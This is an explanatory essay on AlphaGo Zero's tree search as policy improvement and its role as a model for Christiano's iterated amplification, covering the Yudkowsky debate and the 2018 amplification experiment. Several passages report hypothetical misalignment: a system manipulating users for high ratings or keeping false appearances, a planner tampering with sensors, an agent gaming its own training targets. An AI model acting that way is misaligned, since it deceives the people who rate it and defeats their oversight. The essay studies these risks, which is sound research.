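### When search makes a policy better

AlphaGo Zero's designers chose its selection formula largely by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the formula achieves. They showed that the shares of visits approach the policy y that maximises

Σₐ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(p, y).

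The first part rewards moves with high values. The second part penalises y for departing from the network's policy p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, y). The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N/(m + N), where N is the number of simulations and m the number of moves. This weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the best policy stays near the network's in a short search and depends more on the values found as the search gets longer.

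In the three-move position, λ is about 0.05 after 1,600 simulations. The exact solution is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, which matches the visit shares to two decimal places. With only four simulations, the approximation is poor. If the first simulation tries A, every visit returns the values in the table, and unvisited moves count as 0, the formula chooses A, B and A for the next three simulations. The visit shares are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Playing according to these shares has an expected value of 0.133, compared with 0.144 for the network's policy without search, so training on them would make the policy worse.

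Even with so few simulations, the exact solution would have done better. With the same values and λ at 0.57, its level for four simulations, the exact solution assigns probabilities of about 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, for an expected value of 0.150. Four visits can express probabilities only in multiples of a quarter, and visit counts record nothing about a move the search never tried. Grill and colleagues proposed using the exact solution to guide the search, choose the move and train the network. They tested this with a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own simulator. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, their variant clearly outperformed the original at five simulations per move, mostly because it gave the network a better training target. The two performed comparably at around 24 simulations. The tests covered video games and simulated control tasks but no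 board games.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example of failure. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing moves with those probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. A search that has time to examine only two moves always gets 0 if it examines the two most probable and plays the better one. This matters in Go, where there can be 362 possible moves.

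Their modified program first chooses at random which moves to search. It adds a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability, and searches the moves with the highest totals. Taking only the move with the highest total would be equivalent to drawing one move from the network's policy, a known property of the Gumbel distribution. After evaluating the selected moves, the program adds to each total an amount that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total.

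This can't lower the expected value, because a move can overtake the original favourite only if its value is higher. In the example, the third move gets into the search 49 per cent of the time. If the program gives values enough weight, it plays that move whenever the search includes it, which raises the average from 0.2 to 0.49. This guarantee holds only if the search evaluates the moves correctly, and a value network can be wrong.

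Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. Moves that the search visited get the values it found, and unvisited moves get the network's average value for the position, so they count as neither good nor bad. The resulting programs matched the best previous results in Go, chess and Atari video games, and did much better than earlier versions when planning with few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues note that AlphaZero's original method works well when simulations are plentiful compared with the number of moves. Researchers are still refining the policy inside the search, as in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026).

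If MCTS is one way to solve this optimisation problem, other methods might also work. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined a regularised update of this kind with a learned model and matched MuZero's performance on Atari games without a deep search. The result may not carry over to games such as Go, where a single reply many moves ahead can decide the outcome. It does show that the loop needs some reliable way to improve the policy, of which deep tree search is only one.

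### How much of the search the network absorbs

AlphaGo Zero's ratings compare one network with and without search, but they don't show how much more training the network would have needed to play as well without search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played saved versions of them against each other. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice the computation of its opponent won about two-thirds of their games.

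Jones then varied the search during play on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. For each tenfold increase in training computation, the program could reach the same strength with a search about 15 times smaller. At that rate, a program that searches 64 positions per move could keep its strength with a single evaluation per move after roughly 34 times more training computation. This trade-off surprised Jones, who had expected greater strength to require much less computation during play than in training. He suggests that a search during play only has to solve the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

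More training can therefore replace search at a steady rate, but that rate applies to a fixed level of strength. At any level short of perfect play, the better-trained network can also search and become stronger still. Jones's best programs had already reached perfect play on the 9×9 board, so his experiments can't show how this tradeoff works in a game with far more left to discover, such as Go.

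Network size may also limit how much a network can learn from the search. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how playing strength depends on network size and computation in the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago. If the same relation held in Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. Part of the 2,130-point gap in Go might then exist because the network was too small. Neumann and Gros caution that the games differ too much to be sure. They also point out that smaller networks need less computation per evaluation, which matters when a program has limited time to choose a move.

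## How AlphaGo Zero became a model for iterated amplification

*Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues on 19 October 2017. On the same day, Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called the program a "nice proof-of-concept" of a strategy for building aligned AI. By aligned he means that the AI is trying to do what its users want, even if it sometimes fails. He had described the strategy a year earlier.

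### The proposal before AlphaGo Zero

In October 2016, Christiano set out the problem of capability amplification. His starting point was that it is hard to specify what a powerful AI system should do. A system that only imitates people can't improve on them, and a simple goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leaves out most of what people care about. He suggested that researchers specify a way to turn any policy into a better one, instead of specifying good behaviour directly.

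In one of his examples, a question-answering system can't answer on its own whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but a person can work it out by asking the system other questions. The person asks how to measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The system answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

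Before AlphaGo Zero, Christiano had also considered what happens when amplification is repeated. If it starts from a policy that does nothing, the first amplified policy is a person working alone, the second is a person who can consult the first, and so on. He argued that, under some simplifying assumptions, this sequence converges to a fixed point.

The following January, Christiano (2017) presented the plan as a loop on a few slides in *Scalable AI control*. An expert trains a weak agent, the agent and expert work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. In a fuller version that March, he imagined giving a person an hour to make each decision and letting them consult the model thousands of times. He thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the strategy could eventually produce safe versions of the best model-free reinforcement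 learning agents, which learn what to do without using a model of their environment to plan. He expected systems that plan extensively to be an obstacle, and AlphaGo Zero is such a system.

In March 2017, Christiano compared a chain of separate agents, each training the next, with a single agent that helps to produce its own training targets. He thought the single agent more practical but also riskier, because it might learn to manipulate the targets in its own favour. AlphaGo Zero later showed that something close to the single-agent version could learn stably, starting from random play. It couldn't test the risk of manipulation, though, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

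Christiano also became more hopeful about capability amplification. In 2016 he considered it less tractable than his other research problems and a poor choice for machine-learning researchers. By October 2017 he called it "a tractable problem today" and suggested testing candidate solutions inside AlphaGo Zero's architecture. He doesn't explain the change, so it is unclear how much AlphaGo Zero contributed. He later wrote that training methods would probably take this form even if nobody read his work, and noted that AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration had appeared around the same time.

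### The argument of October 2017

The argument in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward function, and it isn't clear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about.
2. AlphaGo Zero instead takes a policy improvement operator, MCTS, and converges towards a fixed point of that operator.
3. If researchers can find an operator that improves a policy while preserving its alignment, they can use it in the same algorithm.
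4. Starting from a policy that is close enough to aligned, the algorithm would then produce policies that are both very powerful and aligned.

An optimiser may exploit the gap between a reward function and its purpose. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report. Such a system might keep up false appearances, or manipulate people into giving it high ratings.

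AlphaGo Zero contrasts less sharply with reinforcement learning than Christiano's wording suggests, because it has a reward function, the result of the game. The contrast holds for its move probabilities, which are trained to match the search rather than directly on wins. But its value estimates are trained on game results. Whether the loop can work without any external objective is a separate dispute.

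The fixed point is also an idealisation. Search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at the end of training, so the network was far from a policy that search would leave unchanged. This does little to weaken the argument about alignment, because if the starting policy is aligned and every round preserves alignment, the policy is aligned whenever training stops.

That reasoning is a proof by induction, and it works only if each round is very reliable. If each round independently had a 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be about 37 per cent. Christiano had acknowledged in March 2017 that an agent may be safe only with high probability, and that the chance of failure may grow quickly from round to round. He expected some versions of the algorithm to need changes to prevent this.

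Steady improvement also doesn't guarantee great ability, because the gains could shrink towards a ceiling. In 2016 Christiano called such a ceiling an *obstruction*, meaning a way to divide policies into a lower and a higher group such that amplification can never lift a policy from the lower group into the higher one. Amplification could therefore preserve alignment perfectly but stop improving the policy at an unimpressive level.

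The argument also leaves out distillation. Even if the operator preserves alignment, the network trained to imitate it may learn something else. A commenter on the post raised this problem and thought it was the hardest part of the approach. He also doubted that a training step safe enough to trust could compete with unrestricted training. He guessed that there was a 10 per cent chance that the safe approach would take at most five times as long to reach a comparable system, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. These numbers are intuitions, but the worry is reasonable, and the AlphaGo Zero example doesn't resolve it. Christiano later wrote that he expected at least one of the two steps, amplification or distillation, to contain almost all of the difficulty.

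### Why tree search would not be enough

In the October post, Christiano says that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, and he does not propose using it outside games. MCTS searches for the actions that score best. In Go, winning is the whole aim, so a higher-scoring move is a better move. A simple real-world goal leaves out things people care about, and a stronger search is more likely to find actions that score well at the expense of those things.

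In March 2018, he worked through a system of this kind in more detail. It has a policy and a value function trained roughly like AlphaZero's. A separate model predicts what the system will observe after each action. People rate sequences of actions and predicted observations, and another model learns to predict their ratings. MCTS then searches for the sequence with the highest predicted rating.

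As the plans become more complex, people can no longer follow the reason for each action and have to judge a plan by what the sensors will show. Tampering with the sensors may then earn a high rating more easily than improving the world. Christiano argued that the search would actively look for such plans, including ones too subtle for people to detect. Better networks would make the search better at finding them.

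Christiano thought that letting a policy "think longer" might avoid this problem. A question-answering system could break a question into parts, answer each one and combine the results. Or a policy could repeatedly update a "cognitive workspace", much as a person rereads and revises a page of notes. In both cases the policy uses its own judgement to choose what to consider next, and it has no separate score for choosing between conclusions. Christiano suggested that if the policy already "wants" to be aligned, in some sense, more thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned.

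The least certain part of the argument is whether good intentions survive longer thought. People with good intentions often notice mistakes when they have more time, but they can also reason their way to a bad conclusion. AlphaGo Zero supports the claim that a network can learn from the results of a slow process and then make that process stronger. It doesn't bear on whether good intentions survive, because a Go program has no intentions towards its users.

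### From a search tree to a team of assistants

Suppose someone wants to build a personal assistant that is better at the job than any human. She starts by training a model to imitate how she would do the job herself. This would take much better imitation learning than was available in 2018, since the model has to understand instructions, write emails and plan meetings nearly as well as she does. The model is no more skilled than she is, but it works faster and she can run many copies at once.

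She then does the job with the copies' help. One copy finds the best time for a client's regular team meeting, another decides what to order for the client's lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. She combines their answers into better decisions than she or the model would make alone. A second model learns to reproduce these decisions quickly. She then works with copies of the second model, and their joint decisions train a third model.

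Each round could roughly double the work one model can do. Suppose the person always uses two copies of the previous model, and each model imitates its teacher perfectly. The first model does the work of one person. The second does the work of a person with two helpers, or three people, and the third does the work of seven. The nth model does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 for the tenth. Christiano and colleagues similarly describe the hoped-for result as an agent that approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

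The parts of the two systems correspond as follows:

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Network that gives move probabilities and a value | Model that answers questions or carries out tasks |
| Amplification | MCTS with 1,600 simulations | A person who consults many copies of the model |
| Result of one call | An evaluation of one position | An answer to one part of the task |
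| Training target | Visit counts from the search | The answer or decision that the person reaches |
| Distillation | Training the network to match the visit counts | Training the model to reproduce the answer |
| Starting point | Random network | A random model, or one that imitates the person |
| Fixed point | Search no longer changes the move probabilities | Consulting the copies no longer changes the answer |
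| Outside check | Result of the finished game | None in the basic scheme |

The comparison is loosest for the amplification step. MCTS is a fixed algorithm, and it helps for a well-understood reason, which is that it uses the exact rules of the game to look further ahead than the network does alone. In iterated amplification, a person decides how to divide each task and how to use the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe their key assumption as being that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy.

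They give reasons to think this requires less than it seems to. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one still provide a useful training target. The copies can work one after another if the task is hard to do in parallel. Because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, the person doesn't have to manage the politics and conflicting interests of a human team. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite those difficulties.

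This is a good reason to expect the first few rounds to help, but later rounds are harder to judge. In Hex, the gain from search shrank as training went on. The gain from delegation may shrink too, perhaps long before the model is as capable as its designers hope.

Christiano had described a task that delegation might not solve. A team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to learn the subject, in which case the team would have to write correct sentences about a theory that no member understands. He called this a hard problem. Go has no such barrier in principle, because a search with unlimited time could examine every continuation.

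The training targets differ as well. Visit counts show how close the second-best move came to the best, whereas a person's final answer usually doesn't show which alternatives she nearly chose. A model might recover some of this information from many similar examples, but it learns less from each one.

Human time is also far more expensive than AlphaGo Zero's searches, which took a fraction of a second each. In March 2017, Christiano hoped to consult the amplified system much less often. In one of his examples, it is consulted once for every 10,000 calls to the model, and each consultation costs as much as 1,000 calls. That adds 0.01% × 1,000, or 10 per cent, to the cost of training. If making training safer adds another 10 per cent, the total overhead is 20 per cent. AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence that consulting so rarely would be enough, because it searched before every move of its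 training games.

The table also covers only the version in which the model imitates the amplified system. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead use the amplified system to define a reward function, which the model would learn to maximise. This version resembles AlphaGo Zero less closely, and it brings back an optimiser that can exploit mistakes in its reward. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the judge is a person assisted by many copies of the model, and together they may catch exploits that a person alone would miss.

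### Two errors about AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the program inaccurately in two places. He writes that the program learns both its move probabilities and its value function by supervised learning, and that "once we have these two functions" it uses them to guide its search. This sounds as though training finishes before search begins, which is roughly how AlphaGo Fan worked. But AlphaGo Zero searches from its first training game, when its network is still random.

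This mistake has little effect on Christiano's argument, which relies on a training loop that AlphaGo Fan lacked. He correctly explains that the search gets stronger as the move probabilities improve, and that the probabilities are then trained on the stronger search. The term "supervised learning" is also defensible, although Silver and colleagues describe the algorithm as based solely on reinforcement learning. Each update fits the network to given targets, as in supervised learning, but the targets come from the program's own searches and games.

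The other, more important error is Christiano's description of the amplification step as MCTS together with "a rollout to see who wins". AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's value estimates instead of rollouts. He may have been thinking of the self-play games, but those supply training targets and aren't part of the search.

Rollouts would give every search the results of many finished games, even if the moves in them were poor. AlphaGo Zero doesn't use rollouts, so errors in the network's value estimates can persist until training on the results of finished games corrects them. Without that correction, the program could keep searching and imitating until it reached a bad fixed point, settling on the moves its wrong estimates favoured. The loop therefore owes its success to both the search and the training that corrects the value estimates.

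The correction makes AlphaGo Zero more like iterated amplification in one respect, because a person who consults copies of a model also relies on the model's judgement at most steps. But it weakens the precedent as support for the second step of Christiano's argument, where he credits the improvement operator alone. It doesn't affect the conditional claim in the third and fourth steps, which is about an operator that researchers have yet to find and doesn't depend on how AlphaGo Zero evaluates positions.

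### Expert iteration without self-play

Christiano has rejected the idea that iterated amplification is a kind of self-play, though it is easy to read it that way because the best-known examples are board game programs. He considers expert iteration "orthogonal to self-play", meaning that a system can have either one without the other. His example is MuZero, which he thought used the same loop on single-player games. In his view, AlphaGo Zero and the early expert iteration program just happened to play board games.

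Older systems support his view. Lagoudakis and Parr's programs used their own rollouts to learn to balance a pendulum and ride a bicycle, tasks with no opponent. Conversely, the version of REINFORCE that the Hex group tested learned through self-play with no search to imitate.

Self-play has two uses in Go apart from the improvement loop. It provides an opponent that improves along with the program, so the games stay close enough to be informative. It also lets the network choose its opponent's replies, so the program needs no separate model of how the opponent will behave. The personal assistant gets neither benefit, because the copies of the model that help her are on her side. They correspond to the network's many evaluations within a single search, not to the two players. If she wants to know how a client will react to a new meeting time, consulting more copies only gives her more predictions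 from the same model.

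## Training without an external reward: the dispute and the 2018 experiment

AlphaGo Zero's value estimates can go wrong, but training on the results of finished games keeps correcting them. The basic form of iterated amplification has no such external result to train on. A person combines the model's answers, and the model trains on whatever the person concludes. In 2018, researchers began to argue about whether this process can stay accurate.

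The pile of stones can serve as an illustration, although nobody in the dispute used it. Two players still take one or two stones in turn, but suppose that the rule about who wins is missing. The values of the different piles must still agree with each other. A player who chooses the best move leaves the pile that is worth least to the opponent, so V(n) = 1 − min[V(n−1), V(n−2)]. With one stone there is only one move, so V(1) = 1 − V(0). Nothing determines V(0), and all three of these sets of values satisfy the equations:

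| Stones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the last stone wins | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking the last stone loses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A player who uses the first set leaves a multiple of three stones whenever possible. A player who uses the second set leaves one more than a multiple of three, which is good play if the aim is to lose the original game. To a player who uses the third set, every move looks equally good.

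Each set is a fixed point, so more rounds of lookahead and learning change nothing. Deeper search doesn't help either, because even a search that reaches the empty pile needs a value for it, and only the rule about the end of the game supplies one. Training leads to the winning strategy if that value is below 0.5 and the losing one if it is above. Samuel had fixed one weight in his checkers program to prevent a similar reversal.

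### Yudkowsky's recurrent network

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which also includes Christiano's replies. In his view, AlphaGo is aligned because its tree search ends in a "crisp formal loss function", an exact rule that determines which positions count as wins and gives the whole system its aim.

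He then imagined a Go program without such a rule. It is a recurrent neural network, which feeds its internal state back into itself and so can work on a position for any number of steps. Its moves get somewhat better with more steps. A second network learns to predict the first network's state after 100 steps. The first network then starts from that predicted state and runs for another 200 steps, and the second network learns to predict the new result. Running for longer is the amplification step, and predicting the result is the distillation step. A naive supporter of amplification might expect the program to get stronger without limit and to keep trying to win, because the original network was trying to win.

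Yudkowsky stipulated that this network does not keep improving however long it runs. At some point it settles on an opinion or wanders between several, with no outside measure of whether its latest opinion is better than the last. He thought this lack of outside correction explains both the appeal and the weakness of Christiano's plan. Amplification preserves a system's aims because nothing outside overrides the system's own judgement, but for the same reason it can get no further than the original system could by thinking indefinitely.

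*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports part of this behaviour in a real network, the hierarchical reasoning model, a recurrent network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its internal state. It can fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell. The design assumes that the network will stay at a solution once it reaches one, and Ren and Liu attribute the failure to a violation of this assumption. They also found that the network has several fixed points for a puzzle and tends to settle on the first one it finds, even if that one is wrong, and may stay there permanently. These results concern only longer thinking, whereas Yudkowsky's example also includes training on the conclusions. They support his premise that longer thinking can end in a wrong answer, but they don't show how often repeated training would make this worse.

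Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as necessary. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on "good enough answers to the questions we face", even if each person had only a short time. The disagreement then becomes about whether human thought, continued long enough, corrects its own mistakes, rather than about the missing reward.

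Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano might well do so. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person could work for only about a day, because training would need a great many examples, too many to collect from people who each worked for a month. He asked how people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can master algebra by the evening, would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone to use it.

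The agents might follow instructions they didn't understand, like clerks who carry out a computer program by hand. The group might then solve the problem, but the clerks' good intentions would not affect what the program did. Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to combine agents in ways that add ability without adding such optimisation, and wasn't relying on the agents' good intentions to make the whole system good. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would fail if it did. He also proposed settling the disagreement about ability with experiments on simpler tasks.

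### A badly played game still has a winner

A similar exchange took place in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* after Christiano republished the post in January 2019. Charlie Steiner, a reader, pointed out that tree search evaluates future positions and that eventually somebody wins the game, which keeps the move probabilities from "departing reality entirely". He saw nothing comparable to a win when a model learns to predict a person who consults that same model. The training might only search for answers that reproduce themselves, with no guarantee that such answers exist or are good.

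Steiner later added that he had misunderstood part of the proposal. He had pictured a search through the model's own predictions, and the analogy seemed "a lot tighter" to him once he realised that the tree was a task divided into parts. Christiano still agreed with his main point, that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He wrote that this concern was part of the reason for the experiments he had published with Shlegeris and Amodei a few months earlier.

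Another reader, Gurkenglas, asked whether amplification is also grounded, since at some point the person has no model left to consult. Steiner agreed that it is when training data is being collected, but he thought simulation was different, because someone wins a simulated game of Go even when both players make bad or random moves, while a model that answers questions gets no such signal.

Steiner is right about self-play games, but not about most of AlphaGo Zero's searches, which rarely reach the end of a game. The program's advantage comes after the search, when the finished game shows who won, even if no human could have followed the play. Gurkenglas's unaided person can confirm only the answers to simple questions, and the accuracy of answers to harder questions depends on how well people combine the simple ones.

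Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) gave a more hopeful account of how a loop corrects itself. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's plan. Mennen distinguished a player's skill from whether it is trying to win, both of which affect its win rate. A weak Go player may be trying to win and failing, while a program that runs a powerful search on arbitrary position values may be extremely good at reaching certain positions without trying to win at all. AlphaGo Zero behaves a little like this program whenever its network overrates a bad position, because the search then looks for ways to reach it.

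Mennen argued that the search also exposes such mistakes, because the positions that follow turn out to be worth less than the network predicted. Search therefore improves both the program's skill and its aim. Distillation makes both slightly worse because the network copies the search imperfectly. The loop works as long as the next search corrects these errors, and he hoped that a human overseer would do the same in amplification.

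This is a useful way to think about errors in the middle of a loop, but neighbouring values can agree and still be wrong. In the pile of stones, a program with the values of the losing game would have no disagreement to correct, because those values are consistent with each other. A human overseer would need a source of correction as reliable as the results of finished games.

### Questions that never come to an end

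Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an idealised version of amplification in which the same difficulty appears. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This process is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

A commenter, cousin_it, objected that this definition probably has many solutions, some of them strange. The machine might, for example, always return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Such a machine would imitate Hugh perfectly and be useless, just as setting every value to 0.5 satisfies the equations for the stones. Christiano agreed that the definition allows a whole class of solutions unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of questions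 eventually ends. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method to avoid it by luck.

Readers in the same discussion considered how a chain could end. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, no copy ever does any work. He could instead answer the questions he can manage and split the others into smaller ones. The stones game works this way, because every question about a pile leads to questions about smaller piles. The answer for the empty pile then determines all the others, if the player combines them correctly. A person who answers questions without help corresponds to the empty pile, but nothing guarantees that the person will combine answers as reliably as a formula does.

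Even a process with a single, well-defined result may not achieve much. cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, as in his textbook example, but acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. Ten levels contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but cousin_it remained unsure because of the one-day limit. Neither of them had experimental evidence.

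### An experiment without a reward

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the smaller claim that the loop can remain stable and learn correct answers without an external objective. They describe the lack of an external objective as the key difference between their method and expert iteration. In their method, the goal is only implicit in how someone divides a question and combines the answers.

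The 2018 paper's example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Results from a real system might take ten years, which is too slow for training. A person could instead ask about cost, reliability and the needs of different passengers, then decide how much each should count. These decisions include value judgements, which the model would learn along with the facts. If there were an outside measure of which design was better, nobody would need the person's method of dividing the question, since a program could search for whatever best predicted that measure.

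The experiment replaced the person with a short computer program, here called the decomposer. The model was a Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. It received a set of facts and answered questions about them. The facts differed from one example to the next, so the model had to learn a general method. The five tasks, with the number of times each one used the decomposer, were:

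| Task | Question | Facts that the decomposer can look up | Decomposer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Where it goes in one shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | A variable's definition, or one entry in a function's table | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | The value for one input | 10,000 |
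| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | A random neighbour of a point, or whether a link exists | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | A random neighbour, whether two points are connected, or a point's own label | 20,000 |

Four processes ran at the same time. The decomposer answered sampled questions with the current model's help and recorded every decision. A second network learned from these records to imitate the decomposer. The imitator and the model then answered many more questions together, and the model trained to reproduce their final answers. The imitator was meant to save a real person's time, since learning how someone divides questions should take far fewer examples than learning to answer them. During training, nobody checked the model's answers against the correct ones.

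At first the model answered at random, so its help was useless. But the decomposer could solve the easiest questions with lookups alone, and the model learned to copy those answers. The decomposer could then use the model's help to solve slightly harder questions, and the model learned to copy those answers next.

### Thirteen shuffles

Permutation powering shows this growth most clearly. A permutation is a fixed rearrangement of a set of items, such as a shuffle that always moves the cards in the same way. The experiment used up to 64 items, but eight are enough for an invented example:

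| Position before the shuffle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the shuffle | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Here σ(x) is the position after one shuffle, and σᵏ(x) is the position after k shuffles. The decomposer uses σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) for an even number of shuffles and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))) for an odd number.

Suppose the question is where the card in position 1 ends up after 13 shuffles. Thirteen is twice six plus one, so the decomposer first queries the model for where position 1 leads after six shuffles. The model outputs 3. The decomposer then queries it for where position 3 leads after six shuffles, and the model outputs 8. Finally, the decomposer looks up where one shuffle takes position 8 and gets 5. The model then trains on the question about 13 shuffles with the answer 5. This training example leaves out the intermediate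 steps, so the model can learn a different way to compute the answer.

Questions about two or three shuffles require only lookups. The decomposer can use the model's answers to those to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and three more doublings reach 63, the largest number in the experiment. For 63 shuffles, the decomposer needs to ask the model two questions and do one lookup, whereas the rules would require 63 lookups without the model.

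Errors could also roughly double with each level of difficulty. Suppose the model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the answers it copies, and each mistake independently spoils any answer that depends on it. Accuracy would then be 99 per cent on two or three shuffles and 97, 93, 86 and 73 per cent on the four harder groups. Christiano and colleagues found that the decomposer, with the model's help, was only slightly less accurate than the model was one level below. They used a running average of recent versions of the model to produce the training answers, after early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

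The training schedule started with small problems and increased their size whenever the model predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers. This threshold didn't depend on whether those answers were true, so the schedule didn't supply an external objective. The decomposer could return a question mark when the model's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues excluded question marks when calculating the percentage, because a model can easily learn to predict them without mastering the task.

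For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer. Amplification needed less outside expertise but not less training, because the amplified system generated a huge number of training answers for itself. Generating them roughly doubled the computation per question. Each new answer took between three and ten calls to the model and the imitator, and the model trained on it about ten times.

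### Where the correct answers came from

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one "from scratch". That phrase is too strong for these experiments, because the decomposer's lookups ("primitive questions" in the paper) always returned the correct answer. Its rules for dividing questions and combining answers were also correct, because the researchers had written them for tasks they already knew how to solve.

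If the lookup for position 8 had returned 2 instead of 5, or if the rules had contained a mistake, the model would have learned a consistent set of wrong answers. The pile of stones could have been a sixth task. The decomposer would ask who wins from each of the two smaller piles, and report a win if the player facing either one loses. For the empty pile, it would look up the answer that the player to move has lost. Changing that one answer would teach the model to lose, even though training uses no reward. The decomposer's instructions would define who wins, as the reward otherwise does. A language model that judges its own answers may have neither a reward nor instructions that define a correct answer.

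The shortest-path task is closer to the search in a game program. To find the first step of a route, the decomposer queries the model for a candidate, then gets a second by querying again or picking a random neighbour. It uses lookups to check that both candidates are neighbours of the starting point, and keeps the one the model estimates is closer to the destination. Choosing between candidate moves with the model's own estimates is a small policy improvement step, much like MCTS with a value network.

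The decomposer here passes the original question back to the model unchanged, so the questions are not well-founded. The distances are still constrained, because a lookup sets the distance to one wherever a direct link exists, and each further step adds one. Suppose the model's answers route A to the destination through B, and B through A. Each distance would have to be one greater than the other, which is impossible, so this mistake can't become a fixed point. The game of stones has no comparable constraint to rule out an answer of 0.5 everywhere.

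These results answer one part of Yudkowsky's objection by showing that a loop can improve for many rounds and reach correct answers without a reward or anyone grading its answers to whole questions. His recurrent network had no source of correct information after it started, whereas the decomposer brought in reliable facts and rules at every round. But he also argued that a system can't go beyond what it would conclude after unlimited thought. In all five tasks, the decomposer would find the right answer if it had enough time. The researchers had built in the property that Yudkowsky doubted people have, so the experiment couldn't test whether he was right about people.

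Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They chose tasks with computable answers so that they could measure success easily, although the method is meant for tasks without such answers.

The researchers also had to choose the training questions carefully. A model that practised only on questions about 32 to 63 shuffles would never learn to answer the questions about 16 to 31 shuffles that those depend on. In the experiment, the researchers could work out every question the decomposer might ask. The designer of a realistic system would have to anticipate the subquestions people will ask, which is much harder.

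### People in place of the decomposer

OpenAI planned to use real people in later experiments. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation, and that good demonstrations would follow within one or two years. Two years later, another reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. "I think not," the participant replied, adding that progress on easier questions was reasonable but much slower than hoped.

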